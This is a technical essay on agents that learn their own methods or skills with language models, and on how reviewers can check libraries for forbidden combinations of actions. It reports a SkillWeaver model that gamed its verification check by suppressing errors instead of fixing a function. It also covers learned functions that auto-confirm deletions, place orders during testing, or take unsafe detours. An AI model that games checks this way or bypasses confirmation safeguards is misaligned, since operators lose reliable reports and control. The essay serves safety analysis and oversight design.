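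The omission can matter once variables replace the names. Suppose the system learns a method from a plan that rescues Maria and then John from the same location, and replaces their names with ?survivor1 and ?survivor2. The conditions don't require these to be different people. If Maria is the only survivor at a location, the planner could match both variables to her and conclude that the method applies. The second pick-up would then fail because the first would have already removed her from the location.

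Deleted facts also matter when a task requires something to be false. In the search-and-rescue domain, the task checkSurvivors is complete when nobody is left at a location. The drone achieves this by picking people up, which deletes the facts that they are there. But the formula removes only facts that an action adds, so it would keep "nobody is left" as a condition for starting the rescue. The planner could then use the method only when there was nobody to rescue.

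These errors would not cause ChatHTN to return a wrong plan, because it still checks every action and runs the verifier at the end. If a method's conditions are too loose, the planner wastes time on a method that fails. If they are too strict, it queries the model more often than necessary.

The guarantee for plans is therefore stronger than the guarantee for methods. The guarantee for plans holds as long as the action descriptions are accurate, even if regression goes wrong, while the guarantee for methods also depends on regression. Anyone who reviews the library by reading the saved methods, or copies them into a planner without verifiers, is relying on the weaker guarantee.

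### A correct method that the operator would reject

Suppose part of the disaster area is closed to drones because helicopters are landing there. ChatGPT proposes that the drone fly to the closed area, continue to Zulu, pick up Maria, fly back and drop her off. The drone can execute every action, and Maria ends up at the safe haven. The verifier checks only her location, so the plan passes and the learner saves a method.

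Regression doesn't reveal the problem either. The flight into Zulu requires the drone to be in the closed area, but the flight before it puts the drone there and requires it to start at the safe haven. The detour therefore has the same conditions as the direct route, and a reviewer who compared only conditions and effects could not tell the two methods apart. Replacing names with variables makes the problem worse. The closed area becomes a variable too, so unless the flight action restricts its destinations, the saved method allows a stop at any location on the way to the survivor.

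A method is correct if it achieves the annotated effects whenever its conditions hold, and acceptable if the operator would also permit everything the agent does along the way. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues define soundness by whether the effects hold in the state after the task's last action, so their guarantee covers only correctness. The model had no information about the closure unless the state or the actions mentioned it, because ChatHTN's prompts contain nothing else about what the operator wants.

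Learning can also lose restrictions that people have already written down. One of the search-and-rescue methods that Xu and Muñoz-Avila use sends the drone to scan a location only if the weather there is clear. If ChatHTN had to replace this method, regression would include the weather condition only if one of the actions depended on it. Chen and colleagues show the same effect in a harmless example, where a robot brings a cake from the backyard to a kitchen with a dog in it. Regression leaves the dog out because the robot's actions work with or without it. Leaving out irrelevant facts makes a method general, but it also removes any safety rule that the plan would succeed without.

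The operator could prevent the detour by adding a condition to the flight action that forbids closed destinations. This is simple and reliable, but it also blocks authorised flights into the area. The operator could instead record whether the drone has entered the closed area and include this in the task's required effects, like the noPhotoStored fact in the previous section, but would have to do so for every task that might involve flying.

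A third option is to check the whole plan against a separate set of rules. The third version of PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems, can express constraints on what happens during a plan. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) uses such constraints as hard requirements for robot plans, for example that no block may ever be on top of a fragile one. *SLoSa* (2026), which trains a small language model to plan for robots, judges a plan by whether the goal holds in the final state and whether the constraints hold throughout. It counts an executable plan that breaks a constraint as a safety violation, whether or not the plan reaches its goal.

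| Check | What it examines | Result for the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of each action | The state before each step | Passes |
| ChatHTN's verifier task | The state after the task's last step | Passes |
| Constraint against entering the closed area | The whole course of the plan | Fails |

ChatHTN could run a check like this on each finished plan before the agent acts. Somebody would still have to write the constraints, which would cover only the dangers that person had thought of. But one constraint against entering closed areas would cover every task and every method, including methods the system has not learned yet.

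### What the experiments measured

Xu and Muñoz-Avila tested their learner in two domains, package delivery and search and rescue. Each delivery problem involved five packages, three cities, three trucks and one plane, and the plans had about 50 to 80 actions. In each rescue problem, one drone had to find and bring back five survivors, which took 21 to 47 actions.

The experiment started with ten random problems and a complete set of methods written for each domain, eight for deliveries and nine for rescues. Each test removed one method and had ChatHTN attempt all ten problems three times, with GPT-4-turbo as the language model. There were 510 runs with the learner and 510 without it.

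The learner consistently made fewer queries than the version without learning. It also solved at least as many problems, and sometimes more, because each query is another chance for the model to make a mistake. Neither version always succeeded, and both did badly when the missing method was the one for breaking down the top-level task, since the model then had to write the entire plan at once. GPT-4-turbo is an old model, and a newer one would probably fail less often. The verifier would then reject fewer methods, but it would still check only the annotated effects.

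After each problem, the experimenters deleted everything the system had learned. The results therefore show that a method learned while rescuing Maria can help rescue John in the same problem, but not what happens when a library keeps growing. HTN-MAKER's methods began to interfere with one another as its library grew.

The experiment is also informative for someone overseeing such an agent, though Xu and Muñoz-Avila did not design it for that purpose. An operator would normally retire a method by removing it from the library. The experiment repeatedly removed a method and measured how often ChatHTN still completed its task. Each success in a run where the missing method mattered is evidence that deleting a method does not stop ChatHTN from finding another way to do the same thing.

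### Recursive methods and the 2026 follow-up

The 2025 learner saves only fixed sequences of primitive actions, so it cannot learn recursive methods, which call the same task again. For example, the handwritten method for checkSurvivors rescues one survivor and then calls checkSurvivors again for the same location. When nobody is left, a second method ends the process with an action that does nothing, so the two methods work for any number of people.

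ChatGPT's answer contains no such structure. If there are two survivors at a location, the answer is a list of actions that rescues two people, and the learner turns it into a method for exactly two. Applied to three survivors, that method would leave one behind, and the verifier would reject the result. The planner then has to query ChatGPT again, so it ends up with a separate method for each number of survivors.

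This is inefficient, but it makes the methods easier to review. Each method lists every action it can cause, and adding other methods to the library never changes that list. Such a method also satisfies one of Hogg's remedies for unsound combinations, which allowed methods made up entirely of primitive actions. A method with compound subtasks can go wrong when the library grows, as Hogg's three-block pile showed.

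ChatHTN+, the version in *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience*, removes this limit. The model can propose compound subtasks as well as actions, and the system keeps what it has learned from one problem to the next. It starts with no methods, so every method it uses comes from a model's proposal. The researchers tested it in four domains. One, Mystery, is a copy of the transport domain with the meaningful words replaced, so that the model cannot rely on prior knowledge of trucks and packages.

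When ChatHTN+ had to learn while solving the test problems, it succeeded in the two simpler domains but reached the limit of 30 queries and failed on medium and large problems in the other two. According to the paper, the language model sometimes proposed a method that accomplished one task but made a later one impossible. The planner could not identify which earlier choice had caused the problem, so it had to backtrack one step at a time and query the model repeatedly.

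The solution was to have the system practise first. The model solves very small problems, and the learner works through the tasks in those solutions from the simplest to the most complex. After this practice, ChatHTN+ could reuse its methods on much larger problems, including in the domains where it had failed before. In the two simpler domains, however, practising first used more tokens in total than learning on demand. Practice problems chosen by a human expert worked best, and with them the system needed no further queries during the tests.

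This partly tests accumulation, because methods learned from many small problems did work together on larger ones. The researchers measured token use and whether the system could solve the problems, but not whether the plans were acceptable. The failures they describe were discovered only because the planner reached a dead end. A method that takes a detour over a closed area causes no dead end, so ChatHTN+ would keep it and could build other methods on it.

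*Multi-Pass LLM Compilation for HTN Domain Authoring*, by Jacopin and Takahashi, describes a system in which a language model writes a complete HTN domain for a collection of software tools, including the conditions and effects of the primitive actions. In ChatHTN, people write those descriptions, so the verifier can check the model's methods against something the model didn't write. If a model writes both the methods and the action descriptions, it can make the same mistake in both. For example, it might omit that a tool deletes the original file when it makes a copy. A verifier that relied on this description would then approve a method that destroys the user's data.

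## A rescue drone whose approved methods add up to a forbidden plan

ChatHTN's detour over a closed area was a fault in a single method, so a reviewer could have found it by reading that method closely. Other faults appear only when methods are combined. In Hogg's example of the three-block pile, two methods interfered with each other and the task failed, which a verifier can detect. The rescue drone's case is more awkward because every method can work and every task can succeed while the drone still does something its operator has forbidden.

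With its three original methods, the drone can only make a heat scan and then send a position. Suppose the operator allows photographs as long as they stay on the drone until it lands, but forbids sending pictures of survivors over the radio. The drone then learns photoScan, the method from the first section that performs scan by using photograph, and fileReport, which performs report by using sendFiles.

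One reviewer finds that photoScan passes the test for scan, and because the drone can report only by sending a position, the pictures stay on board. A different reviewer looks at fileReport. It also achieves its task, and the file from a heat scan contains no pictures. Both reviewers approve, and the drone now has four plans:

| Plan | Learned methods it uses | What leaves the drone |
|---|---|---|
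| heatScan, sendPosition | None | A position |
| photograph, sendPosition | photoScan | A position |
| heatScan, sendFiles | fileReport | The file from the heat scan |
| photograph, sendFiles | photoScan and fileReport | Photographs of survivors |

The drone can execute all four plans. Taking a photograph stores a file, and sendFiles needs only a stored file and a working link. Without fileReport in the library, the drone would have only the two plans that end in sendPosition. Without photoScan, it would have only the two that begin with heatScan. Either method is safe without the other, but the forbidden plan becomes available once the library contains both, regardless of which was added first.

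Comparing each new method with the existing library would expose the problem, unless the two reviewers worked at the same time, because neither method would be in the library yet.

Withdrawing photoScan afterwards may not be enough either. If the drone still has photographs from an earlier mission in its memory, a heat scan followed by sendFiles will transmit them, so someone has to delete the photographs as well as withdraw the method.

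### How quickly the plans multiply

The drone has four plans because survey has two subtasks with two methods each. If a task has k subtasks, and the first has n₁ methods, the second n₂ and so on, the number of plans is

n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ

This assumes that each method leads to one fixed sequence of actions and that every combination is executable. In practice, the actions' conditions usually rule out some combinations.

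A task with five subtasks and two methods for each allows 2⁵ = 32 plans. Adding a third method for each subtask expands the library from ten methods to fifteen and raises the number of plans to 3⁵ = 243, a more than sevenfold increase. If the new methods arrive one at a time, they add 16, 24, 36, 54 and 81 plans. The reviewer of the last method is deciding on about five times as many new plans as the reviewer of the first, even if the two methods are equally short and simple.

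Reviewers could check pairs of methods instead of whole plans. Fifteen methods, three for each of five subtasks, form 90 pairs that can occur together in a plan. That is a manageable number, but checking pairs misses any harm that takes three methods to produce. The operator might accept any two of a photograph, a survivor's name and a medical note in one transmission, but not all three. And if a method calls its own task again, as the handwritten method for checkSurvivors does, the number of plans is unlimited, so reviewers can't list them all.

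### Three ways an approved repertoire erodes

An approved repertoire can drift from what its approver intended in three ways. New plans can become possible, plans that were already possible can become likely, and the content under an approved name can change.

The drone's forbidden plan is a case of new plans becoming possible. This form of erosion matters most for planners that can act only through their methods, because they cannot take an action without a method for it. The drone could not have sent a photograph until it had both new methods, so a reviewer could have prevented the change when the second was added.

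Now suppose a language-model agent controls the drone and has the same four actions as tools. It can call these tools without a skill, so it could have photographed survivors and sent the files on its first day. Saving a skill that recommends this makes no new plan possible. But the agent may retrieve the skill on every later survey, which would make routine something it might otherwise have done once by chance. A reviewer therefore has to ask what the agent will do more often once it has the skill.

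*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey based on 683 papers, describes how this can happen without an attacker. An agent repeatedly keeps whatever worked in the task at hand. If this selection ignores some of the operator's requirements, the agent can accumulate procedures that violate them. Chen, Feng and colleagues argue that success is evidence that a procedure is useful, but does not give permission to use it more widely. They present this as a possible mechanism and do not claim that usefulness and safety always conflict. They also cite work in which experience from harmless tasks made agents less safe.

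The extension of HTN-MAKER that ranks methods by experience could also make photoScan the drone's usual choice if photographs locate survivors faster than heat scans do, but the set of plans the drone can produce would stay the same.

An approved method can do something new when something it refers to changes. Suppose the drone's software replaces the heat-scan method with photoScan instead of keeping both. The drone now photographs people, even though the method for survey still consists of scan and report, exactly as the operator approved it. The drone still has only one plan for survey, so counting plans would not reveal the change.

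Skills can have the same problem because they often refer to scripts or other skills. If someone edits a script, the instructions to run it stay the same, so a reviewer who compares only the instructions with the approved version will find no difference. An approval would have to cover specific versions of everything the skill depends on, and lapse when any of them changes.

### When a planner can add actions of its own

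Planners with task insertion are more like a language-model agent. *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* (Geier and Bercher, 2011) compares them with standard HTN planners. Both break down tasks with the same methods, but a planner with insertion may then add any primitive actions, as long as it can execute the resulting plan.

The main argument for insertion is flexibility. Geier and Bercher cite the criticism that HTN planning leaves an agent poorly equipped for situations that the people who wrote its methods did not anticipate. For instance, if a hill blocked the drone's radio link, a planner with insertion could add a climb even if no method included one.

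That flexibility weakens the approver's control. With its original three methods, the drone could now add sendFiles after sendPosition, which is harmless because the only file comes from a heat scan. It could not add photograph, but only because heatScan and photograph both require an unscanned zone, and the zone no longer counts as unscanned after either one runs.

Once photoScan is in the library, the planner can break survey into photograph and sendPosition and then add sendFiles. Photographs then leave the drone even though nobody approved fileReport, whereas photoScan alone was safe under standard HTN planning. A planner that looks for short plans would have no reason to add sendFiles, but the methods don't prevent it.

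When a planner can insert steps of its own, the methods still determine what a plan must contain, but no longer what it must leave out. A language-model agent's skills don't guarantee even the required steps, because the agent can skip steps as well as add them. If a skill includes a step for deleting photographs before transmitting, the agent may transmit without deleting them.

An operator who allows insertion can still constrain the states a plan may reach. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with Task Insertion and State Constraints* (2017) adds such constraints to this kind of planning and proves that they do not raise the computational complexity of deciding whether a plan exists. The constraints apply whether an action came from a method or the planner inserted it.

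### Which libraries a program can check

Nobody can read infinitely many plans, and even 243 are tedious to read, so a program that checks whether the methods allow a forbidden plan would be useful. For HTN planning in general, no program can do this reliably. Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994), in *HTN Planning*, analysed how the difficulty of planning depends on the form of the tasks and methods. Without restrictions on that form, even the question of whether any plan exists is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

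Geier and Bercher reproduce the proof in a simpler setting. It starts from two context-free grammars, in which every rule rewrites a single symbol. No algorithm can always tell whether two such grammars have a word in common. The proof turns this question into a planning problem with two tasks, one for each grammar, which the planner can interleave. The conditions of the actions force the tasks to take turns, so that each time the first produces a letter, the second must produce the same letter next. A complete plan therefore exists exactly when the grammars share a word. An algorithm that could always decide whether a plan exists would also solve the grammar problem, so no such algorithm can exist.

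The result also applies to forbidden plans. If we add one forbidden action to the end of any planning problem, the methods allow a forbidden plan exactly when the original problem had a solution. A program can search through longer and longer plans and will eventually find a forbidden one if it exists, but if none exists, the search may never end. Testing can therefore show that such a library is unsafe, but it may never show that the library is safe.

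The proof relies on methods that can repeat without limit and tasks that the planner can interleave. Removing either feature makes the question decidable. If no task can lead back to itself, the set of plans is finite. If every method fixes the order of its subtasks, there can be infinitely many plans, but their structure is simple enough to decide the question. The drone's methods meet both restrictions.

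Task insertion makes the question decidable as well. In Geier and Bercher's proof, the planner can cut out any repetition in the way it broke down the tasks and put the missing actions back by insertion. They conclude that if a plan exists at all, there is one with at most

b^|C| × (2^|L| + 1)

actions, where b is the largest number of subtasks in a method, |C| the number of compound tasks and |L| the number of facts. The drone has three compound tasks, eight facts and at most two subtasks per method, so the limit is 2³ × (2⁸ + 1) = 2,056 actions. Its shortest plan has two. The limit is useless as an estimate, but it guarantees that a search can stop.

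### Testing a forbidden pattern against every plan

Höller, Behnke and colleagues proved in *Language Classification of Hierarchical Planning Problems* (2014) that methods with ordered subtasks correspond exactly to context-free grammars. They treat each action as a letter and each plan as a word. Every set of plans that such methods can produce is then a context-free language, and every context-free language is the set of plans for some such planning problem.

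Their proof deals with the methods and the actions separately. If one ignores the conditions of the actions, the methods are simply grammar rules:

- survey → scan report
- scan → heatScan or photograph
- report → sendPosition or sendFiles

If one ignores the methods instead, the executable sequences can be recognised by a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states that reads one action at a time and changes state accordingly. The drone's plans are the sequences that both the grammar and the automaton accept. Combining a context-free grammar with a finite automaton in this way always gives a context-free language, and a program can always determine whether such a language contains any words.

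An approver can use the same step to look for forbidden plans. The automaton for the photograph rule needs only three states, which can be called clean (no photographs on board), carrying (at least one photograph on board) and violation (a photograph has left the drone). Photographing moves it from clean to carrying, and sendFiles moves it from carrying to violation. A program then works out, for each task, where the automaton can end up:

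| Task | If the drone starts clean | If it starts out carrying photographs |
|---|---|---|
| scan | Clean or carrying | Carrying |
| report | Clean | Carrying or violation |
| survey | Clean, carrying or violation | Carrying or violation |

The entries for survey come from combining those for scan and report, without listing any plans. If the drone starts clean, scan can leave it carrying photographs, and report can then lead to a violation. Removing either photoScan or fileReport prevents a survey that starts clean from ending in violation, because scan can no longer end in carrying without photoScan, and report can no longer end in violation without fileReport.

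With three states, each task has at most nine combinations of start and end state, whether it has four plans or 243. The approach also handles recursive methods, because the program can keep combining entries until no new ones appear. It also catches violations spread over a long mission. For example, if the drone photographs one zone and reports only a position, then heat-scans another zone and sends its files, the pictures from the first zone are sent too. A test that looked only for photograph directly followed by sendFiles would miss this.

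The table leaves out the actions' conditions, so it can produce false alarms but cannot miss a forbidden plan. An exact test must also track the facts. The automaton that Höller and colleagues use has one state for every possible set of facts and one extra state for sequences that the agent cannot execute, which makes up to 257 states for the drone's eight facts. Each additional fact doubles the number of sets, so for realistic domains a reviewer would have to leave out facts irrelevant to the rule and accept some false alarms.

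The test also does not work in general for methods that let the planner interleave tasks. Executability is itself a pattern that a finite automaton recognises, and Erol and colleagues showed that checking such methods' plans against it is undecidable. A finite automaton also cannot express a rule that requires unlimited counting, such as one deletion for every photograph ever taken.

The test also needs a fixed library. Applying it to ChatHTN would require assuming that the language model could propose any sequence of actions. The result would then always be that the forbidden plan was possible, whatever the library contained.

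### Spera's theorem about joining safe sets

HTN methods are precise enough for this kind of analysis, but most agents do not use them. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proposes a coarser model that applies to any system made of separate capabilities, such as tools and calls to other programs. The model consists of a set V of capabilities and a list of rules. Under each rule, a system with all the capabilities in a set S also gains those in a set T.

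The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything that a system starting with A can obtain. To compute it, one starts with C₀ = A and repeatedly adds the results of every rule whose requirements are already in the set:

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ {all capabilities in T, for each rule (S, T) with S ⊆ Cᵢ}

The process stops when nothing new appears. If F is the set of forbidden capabilities, A is safe when cl(A) contains nothing from F.

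The theorem says that two safe sets can become unsafe when someone joins them, and three capabilities are enough to prove it. Let u₁ be taking photographs, u₂ sending files, and f sending photographs, which is forbidden. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f. Then

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe

Two safe sets of capabilities cannot combine into an unsafe one if every rule requires only one capability, because one of the two sets could already obtain anything the joined set can. The theorem also applies when different drones learn the methods. If one drone learned photoScan and another learned fileReport, each library would pass a complete review on its own, but the forbidden plan would become possible when the operator merged them.

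The model does not represent order, and in it a capability never disappears once a system has it. It would therefore flag a drone that starts each mission with an empty memory and always sends its files before taking photographs. The grammar test can distinguish this drone from a dangerous one.

The result also depends on what counts as a capability. If only the actions that the drone can reach through its methods count, the set becomes unsafe once the drone has the second method. If every action on the drone's list counts, the set was unsafe from the beginning. For a language-model agent, the full list is the right choice, because the agent can call any permitted tool. The test would then flag the agent's permissions before the agent had learned any skills, and it could not detect that a new skill had made the forbidden combination more likely.

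### How much the theorem adds

Spera presents this as the first formal proof of its kind for combinations of AI capabilities, but concedes that the underlying mathematics is not new. The same effect occurs in Horn clauses, the if-then rules of logic programming, and in Petri nets, which model processes that run in parallel. Security researchers have long known that attackers can combine harmless permissions into a dangerous one. His claimed contribution is the application to AI agents and the tools for checking them. He works for Minerva CQ and, according to the paper's first page, a provisional patent covers its methods, so he has a commercial interest in their adoption.

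The simplest and most useful of these tools is computing a closure, which takes time proportional to n + mk, where n is the number of capabilities, m the number of rules and k the largest number of requirements in a rule. Checking one additional rule against everything already in the system takes no longer than that. A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), translates the model into Datalog, a database language built from if-then rules. With this translation, a fuller analysis that also lists the capabilities one step out of reach can be updated with less computation whenever someone changes the rules.

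Not all of Spera's other mathematical claims hold up. He proves that detecting capabilities that arise only through joint requirements is P-complete, so computers can do it efficiently but probably cannot speed it up much by dividing the work among many processors. He calls a set minimally unsafe if it is unsafe but becomes safe when any one member is removed, and he claims that deciding whether a given set is minimally unsafe is coNP-complete, which would mean that no efficient method is likely to exist. This claim appears to be wrong, because one can compute the closure of the whole set and then of the set without each member in turn. For a set of ten capabilities, that takes eleven quick computations. Listing all minimally unsafe sets can still be hard because there may be a huge number of them.

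Another theorem in the paper states that the benefit of adding capabilities is submodular, meaning that the gain from adding a capability never grows as the system acquires others. The three-element example contradicts this. Adding u₂ to an empty set gains one capability, while adding it to a set that contains u₁ gains two, u₂ and f. The paper uses the theorem to guarantee that choosing the most productive capability at each step is nearly optimal, so this guarantee fails too. The theorem about joining safe sets does not depend on either claim.

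Spera examined 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks to find out how common joint dependencies are. A sequence has a joint dependency when some step needs the results of several earlier steps together, as when a travel agent's program needs both a price and a visa check before it books a flight. He found at least one in 42.6% of the sequences (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%), with a share of 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

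The 42.6% figure shows only that the kind of dependency the theorem requires is common in tasks that involve several tools, not that those sequences were dangerous. Spera says the figures are not evidence of any real incident. An automatic rule identified the dependencies in ToolBench. Two people checked a tenth of the data by hand and largely agreed with each other, but the same team processed both datasets. The paper describes two further benchmarks as a replication, but their results are still pending.

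The greatest practical difficulty is knowing the rules in advance. The closure computation finds the forbidden result only because someone has already listed the rule that photographs and file transmission together lead to it. Spera's abstract gives a figure for how many recorded runs would be enough to learn such rules, but the paper's section on future research calls this an open problem. Similarly, the grammar test finds every plan that matches the forbidden pattern, but a person has to write that pattern.

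### Reviewing the library instead of the method

Despite these limits, the drone's case is a strong argument for reviewing the whole library each time, though the reviewer does not have to start from scratch. If the library was safe before, and the reviewer checks the new method together with everything already in it, the library is safe afterwards. This holds for every later addition, as long as reviews take place one after another. A full new review is needed when the operator forbids something new, an action changes, or someone merges two libraries.

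photoScan and fileReport are unsafe together, so the drone's largest safe library contains the original three methods and only one of these two. The choice should depend on the operator's priorities rather than the order in which the drone learned the methods. If it learned photoScan first, a reviewer who simply rejects unsafe additions will reject fileReport, although the operator might prefer it.

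The operator may also be able to keep both. Spera argues that better design of the individual components cannot repair the failure, but this holds only while the rules for combining them stay fixed. The operator can reuse the fact noPhotoStored, which photograph deletes, as a condition of sendFiles. The drone then cannot send files while it has pictures on board, but the other three plans still work. This condition protects against every future method, and even against actions that a planner with task insertion adds on its own. However, it also stops the drone from transmitting photographs when a rescuer has good reason to ask for them.

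A library of written skills has no grammar for a reviewer to test. The reviewer could find some dangerous combinations by reading the new skill alongside those the agent might retrieve for the same task. Because the agent can also ignore its skills or depart from them, the reviewer would have to run the agent with the full library installed and compare its behavior before and after the skill is added. A single successful run of the new skill provides little evidence about dangerous combinations or changes in the agent's behavior.

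## Voyager and later web agents: skills admitted after a success check or a test

ChatHTN's verifier compares each plan with effects that people have written down. Most language-model agents have no formal description of their tasks, so either a model judges whether the task succeeded or the system runs the new skill to see whether it works. Voyager, a Minecraft agent, set this pattern in 2023 and is one of only two systems from that year in Li's survey.

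### How Voyager adds a skill

Minecraft players gather materials and make tools, and better tools let them reach rarer materials. The game sets no final goal. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 play it by writing programs, without retraining the model or giving it human help.

Voyager prompts GPT-4 to propose a task that is new but not too hard, such as mining three logs. The prompt lists what the agent is carrying, what is nearby, and which earlier tasks succeeded or failed. GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript function for the task, using ready-made commands such as `mineBlock` and `craftItem`, which correspond to a planner's primitive actions. Voyager runs the function in the game and returns any error messages and game feedback to GPT-4, which revises the code. After four failed rounds, Voyager moves on to another task.

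A separate GPT-4 instance, the critic, judges each run. It receives the task, advice on how to do it, and the agent's state afterwards, including its inventory, health and position. It does not receive the code. If the critic reports success, Voyager saves the function immediately. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes a short description of the function, and Voyager stores the function under a list of numbers that represents the description's meaning. For each new task, Voyager retrieves the five functions whose descriptions fit best and adds them to GPT-4's prompt, so that new functions can call old ones.

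The critic is therefore the same model that wrote the function, given a different prompt, and it checks whether the task succeeded. Li's table lists this check as a unit test, but a unit test would run the function by itself on chosen inputs, whereas the critic judges the outcome of one run. The evidence comes from the game, which reduces the risk of using the same model for both roles. For example, GPT-4 tends to treat cobblestone as furnace fuel. If it writes a function that relies on this, the iron will be missing from the inventory, even if the critic makes the same mistake about fuel.

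But the final state is sometimes poor evidence of what happened. In one example in the critic's prompt, rotten flesh in the inventory counts as proof that the agent killed a zombie, though the flesh could be left over from an earlier fight. Wang and colleagues also report the opposite error, in which the critic failed to recognise spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. They tell GPT-4 not to propose building or trading tasks because the critic cannot confirm them from the player's status, and this limits what the agent learns.

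### What the critic and the library contributed

Voyager found 63 different items within 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. Wang and colleagues then removed its components one at a time, and without the critic it found 73% fewer items.

This is strong evidence that the critic helps, but not that it helps by keeping bad functions out of the library. The critic's verdict also determines when Voyager stops revising a function. Without the critic, Voyager revised every function for three rounds, whether or not it already worked. An experiment on admission alone would have used the critic to decide when to stop revising, but saved every function regardless of the verdict.

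Without the skill library, Voyager's progress levelled off in the later stages. The table shows the number of prompting rounds it needed, averaged over three runs unless noted.

| Goal | With the library | Without the library |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 6 | 7 |
| Stone tool | 11 | 9 |
| Iron tool | 21 | 29 |
| Diamond tool | 102 (one run of three) | Not reached in 160 |
| Diamond pickaxe, new world | 19 | 36 (two runs of three) |
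| Golden sword, new world | 18 | 30 |
| Lava bucket, new world | 21 | 27 |
| Compass, new world | 18 | 26 |

For the last four goals, Voyager started in a new world with an empty inventory but kept the functions it had learned. The library made little difference when the goal was a simple tool. On the harder goals that Voyager reached both with and without the library, having it cut the number of rounds by about a fifth to a half. Each goal had only three runs, and the diamond tool result rests on a single success. Still, the library also helped AutoGPT, which had played no part in building it. AutoGPT solved none of the four new-world tasks by itself, but with Voyager's functions it solved three of them at least once.

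### One function from admission to reuse

Wang and colleagues print several stored functions, including `craftWoodenPlanks`, which checks the inventory for any of seven kinds of log and crafts four planks of the matching type. If there is no log, it first calls another function, `mineWoodLog`.

Suppose Voyager was carrying an oak log when it first ran this function. It would have ended up with four oak planks, and the critic would have reported success. Later, GPT-4 writes a function for a wooden pickaxe that calls `craftWoodenPlanks` when the inventory is empty. `craftWoodenPlanks` mines a log but does not check the inventory again, so it has no record of which log it has, cannot choose which planks to craft, and fails. The first run would not have revealed this fault, because a run that starts with a log never reaches the faulty code. The fault is visible in the printed code, although Wang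 and colleagues do not mention it.

This failure produces an error that GPT-4 can work around, but a harmful side effect may produce no error. The prompt tells GPT-4 to collect blocks with the `mineBlock` command, which searches for blocks of a given type within 32 blocks of the agent. A log in the wall of a village house has the same type as a log in a tree, so if `mineWoodLog` uses this command, the agent could take a house apart. The critic would have little chance of detecting the damage, because the inventory would contain the same log either way. Even if the agent dies, the function may still pass the check, because Voyager revives the agent nearby with its inventory intact.

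These faults matter little in a game, and Wang and colleagues say that physical robots would need safety constraints from people. But a fault in `craftWoodenPlanks` can spread to every later function that calls it, and the published algorithm has no step for removing functions.

### SkillWeaver practises on websites

Web agents work on sites where a mistake can cost money or delete data. *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) extended Voyager's approach to these agents by adding a separate test. Its agent explores a website before receiving a task and builds a library of Python functions that control the browser.

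A language model looks at the site and proposes a useful shortcut, such as identifying a pill by its markings. The agent practises it by clicking and typing one step at a time. Another prompted model judges whether the attempt succeeded, using the record of those actions and a screenshot of the result. If it did, a model turns the actions into a function, and the system scans the code for common mistakes.

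SkillWeaver then tests the function. If it needs no inputs beyond the open web page, the system runs it. Otherwise, a language model makes up suitable inputs. When a run fails, the model revises the code. The system runs 160 rounds on each site, and in each round it either attempts a new skill or tests an existing one.

Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4o, now an old model. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites, the learned functions raised its average success rate from 22.6% to 29.8%. SteP, an agent with human-written workflows, reached 33.0%. A weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, improved from 9.2% to 14.1% with functions that GPT-4o had written. On 57 tasks across four live websites, the success rate rose from 40.2% to 56.2%, or from about 23 tasks to 32. The learned functions did not help on the car-sales site, where the agent often failed at the last steps even when its functions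 had brought it to the right page.

SkillWeaver's test for marking a function as verified checked only that it ran without raising an exception, the signal a program gives when it cannot continue. Zheng and colleagues found that the model sometimes exploited this. One function was meant to change a product's stock level but could not find the buttons it needed. The model left this problem unfixed and added checks that made the function print a message and stop whenever a button was missing. The function no longer raised exceptions, so it could pass without changing any stock.

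A valid function can also fail verification because the agent lacks realistic inputs. For example, the agent could not verify a skill for adding a colleague to a software project because it had no real email addresses to try.

Agent Skill Induction, another web agent from 2025, also stores its skills as programs. Li lists its check as a rollout, meaning that the agent runs a candidate program in the environment before keeping it. If the agent repeats the original task with the program, it can check whether the program reproduces what it previously did step by step. This would catch errors in translating those steps into code, but it would give little evidence that the program works on other tasks.

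### Other inputs, changed websites and side effects

How much a passed test says about other inputs depends on how many tests there were. If a skill fails on a share p of all inputs, it passes n independent tests with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

A skill that fails half the time has a 50% chance of passing one test and about a 3% chance of passing five. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%, a reviewer would need 59 tests without a failure. These figures assume that the test inputs resemble those the agent will meet later. A model that makes up the inputs will probably choose ordinary ones, while real users also have unusual names, empty shopping carts and expired cards.

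More testing before a skill is admitted cannot show how it will behave after the website changes. SkillWeaver's functions mostly find buttons by their visible labels. If a shop renames a button, the function usually stops with an error, which is easy to detect. It is worse if the label stays the same but clicking the button does something different. For example, a function that clicks "Next" on the shipping page would also accept paid insurance if the shop had since preselected it there. The operator would have to retest stored skills at intervals or whenever the site changes.

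Testing a skill can itself cause side effects. One SkillWeaver function, `express_checkout`, opens the shopping cart and clicks through to "Place Order". Its notes record a successful run with an order number, so the agent placed an order in the simulated shop while learning. On a live site, every complete test would buy something. The function is correctly implemented, as Zheng and colleagues say, but it does not check the cart's contents, the price or the shipping address.

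Another function deletes merged branches, which are copies of a project's code whose changes are already in the main version. The website requires the user to type "delete" to confirm. The function types it automatically, which removes a safeguard meant to make a person stop and think. A reviewer who checked only whether the branches were gone would count this as a success.

Zheng and colleagues were aware of the danger. On live sites they instructed the agent to avoid actions with side effects, such as creating accounts, and during evaluation they checked every action by hand before the agent executed it. However, their prompt also tells the model to prefer skills that create, modify or search data, because these tend to be more useful. This preference is good for building a capable library, but it favours some of the skills for which a success check is least reliable.

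The agent can practise such skills without harm on a simulated copy of the site, but the operator still has to decide what to check for. For instance, a test could compare the whole database before and after each run and reject any change that the task did not require. This would catch an unwanted order or deletion, but not the agent reading information or sending it elsewhere.

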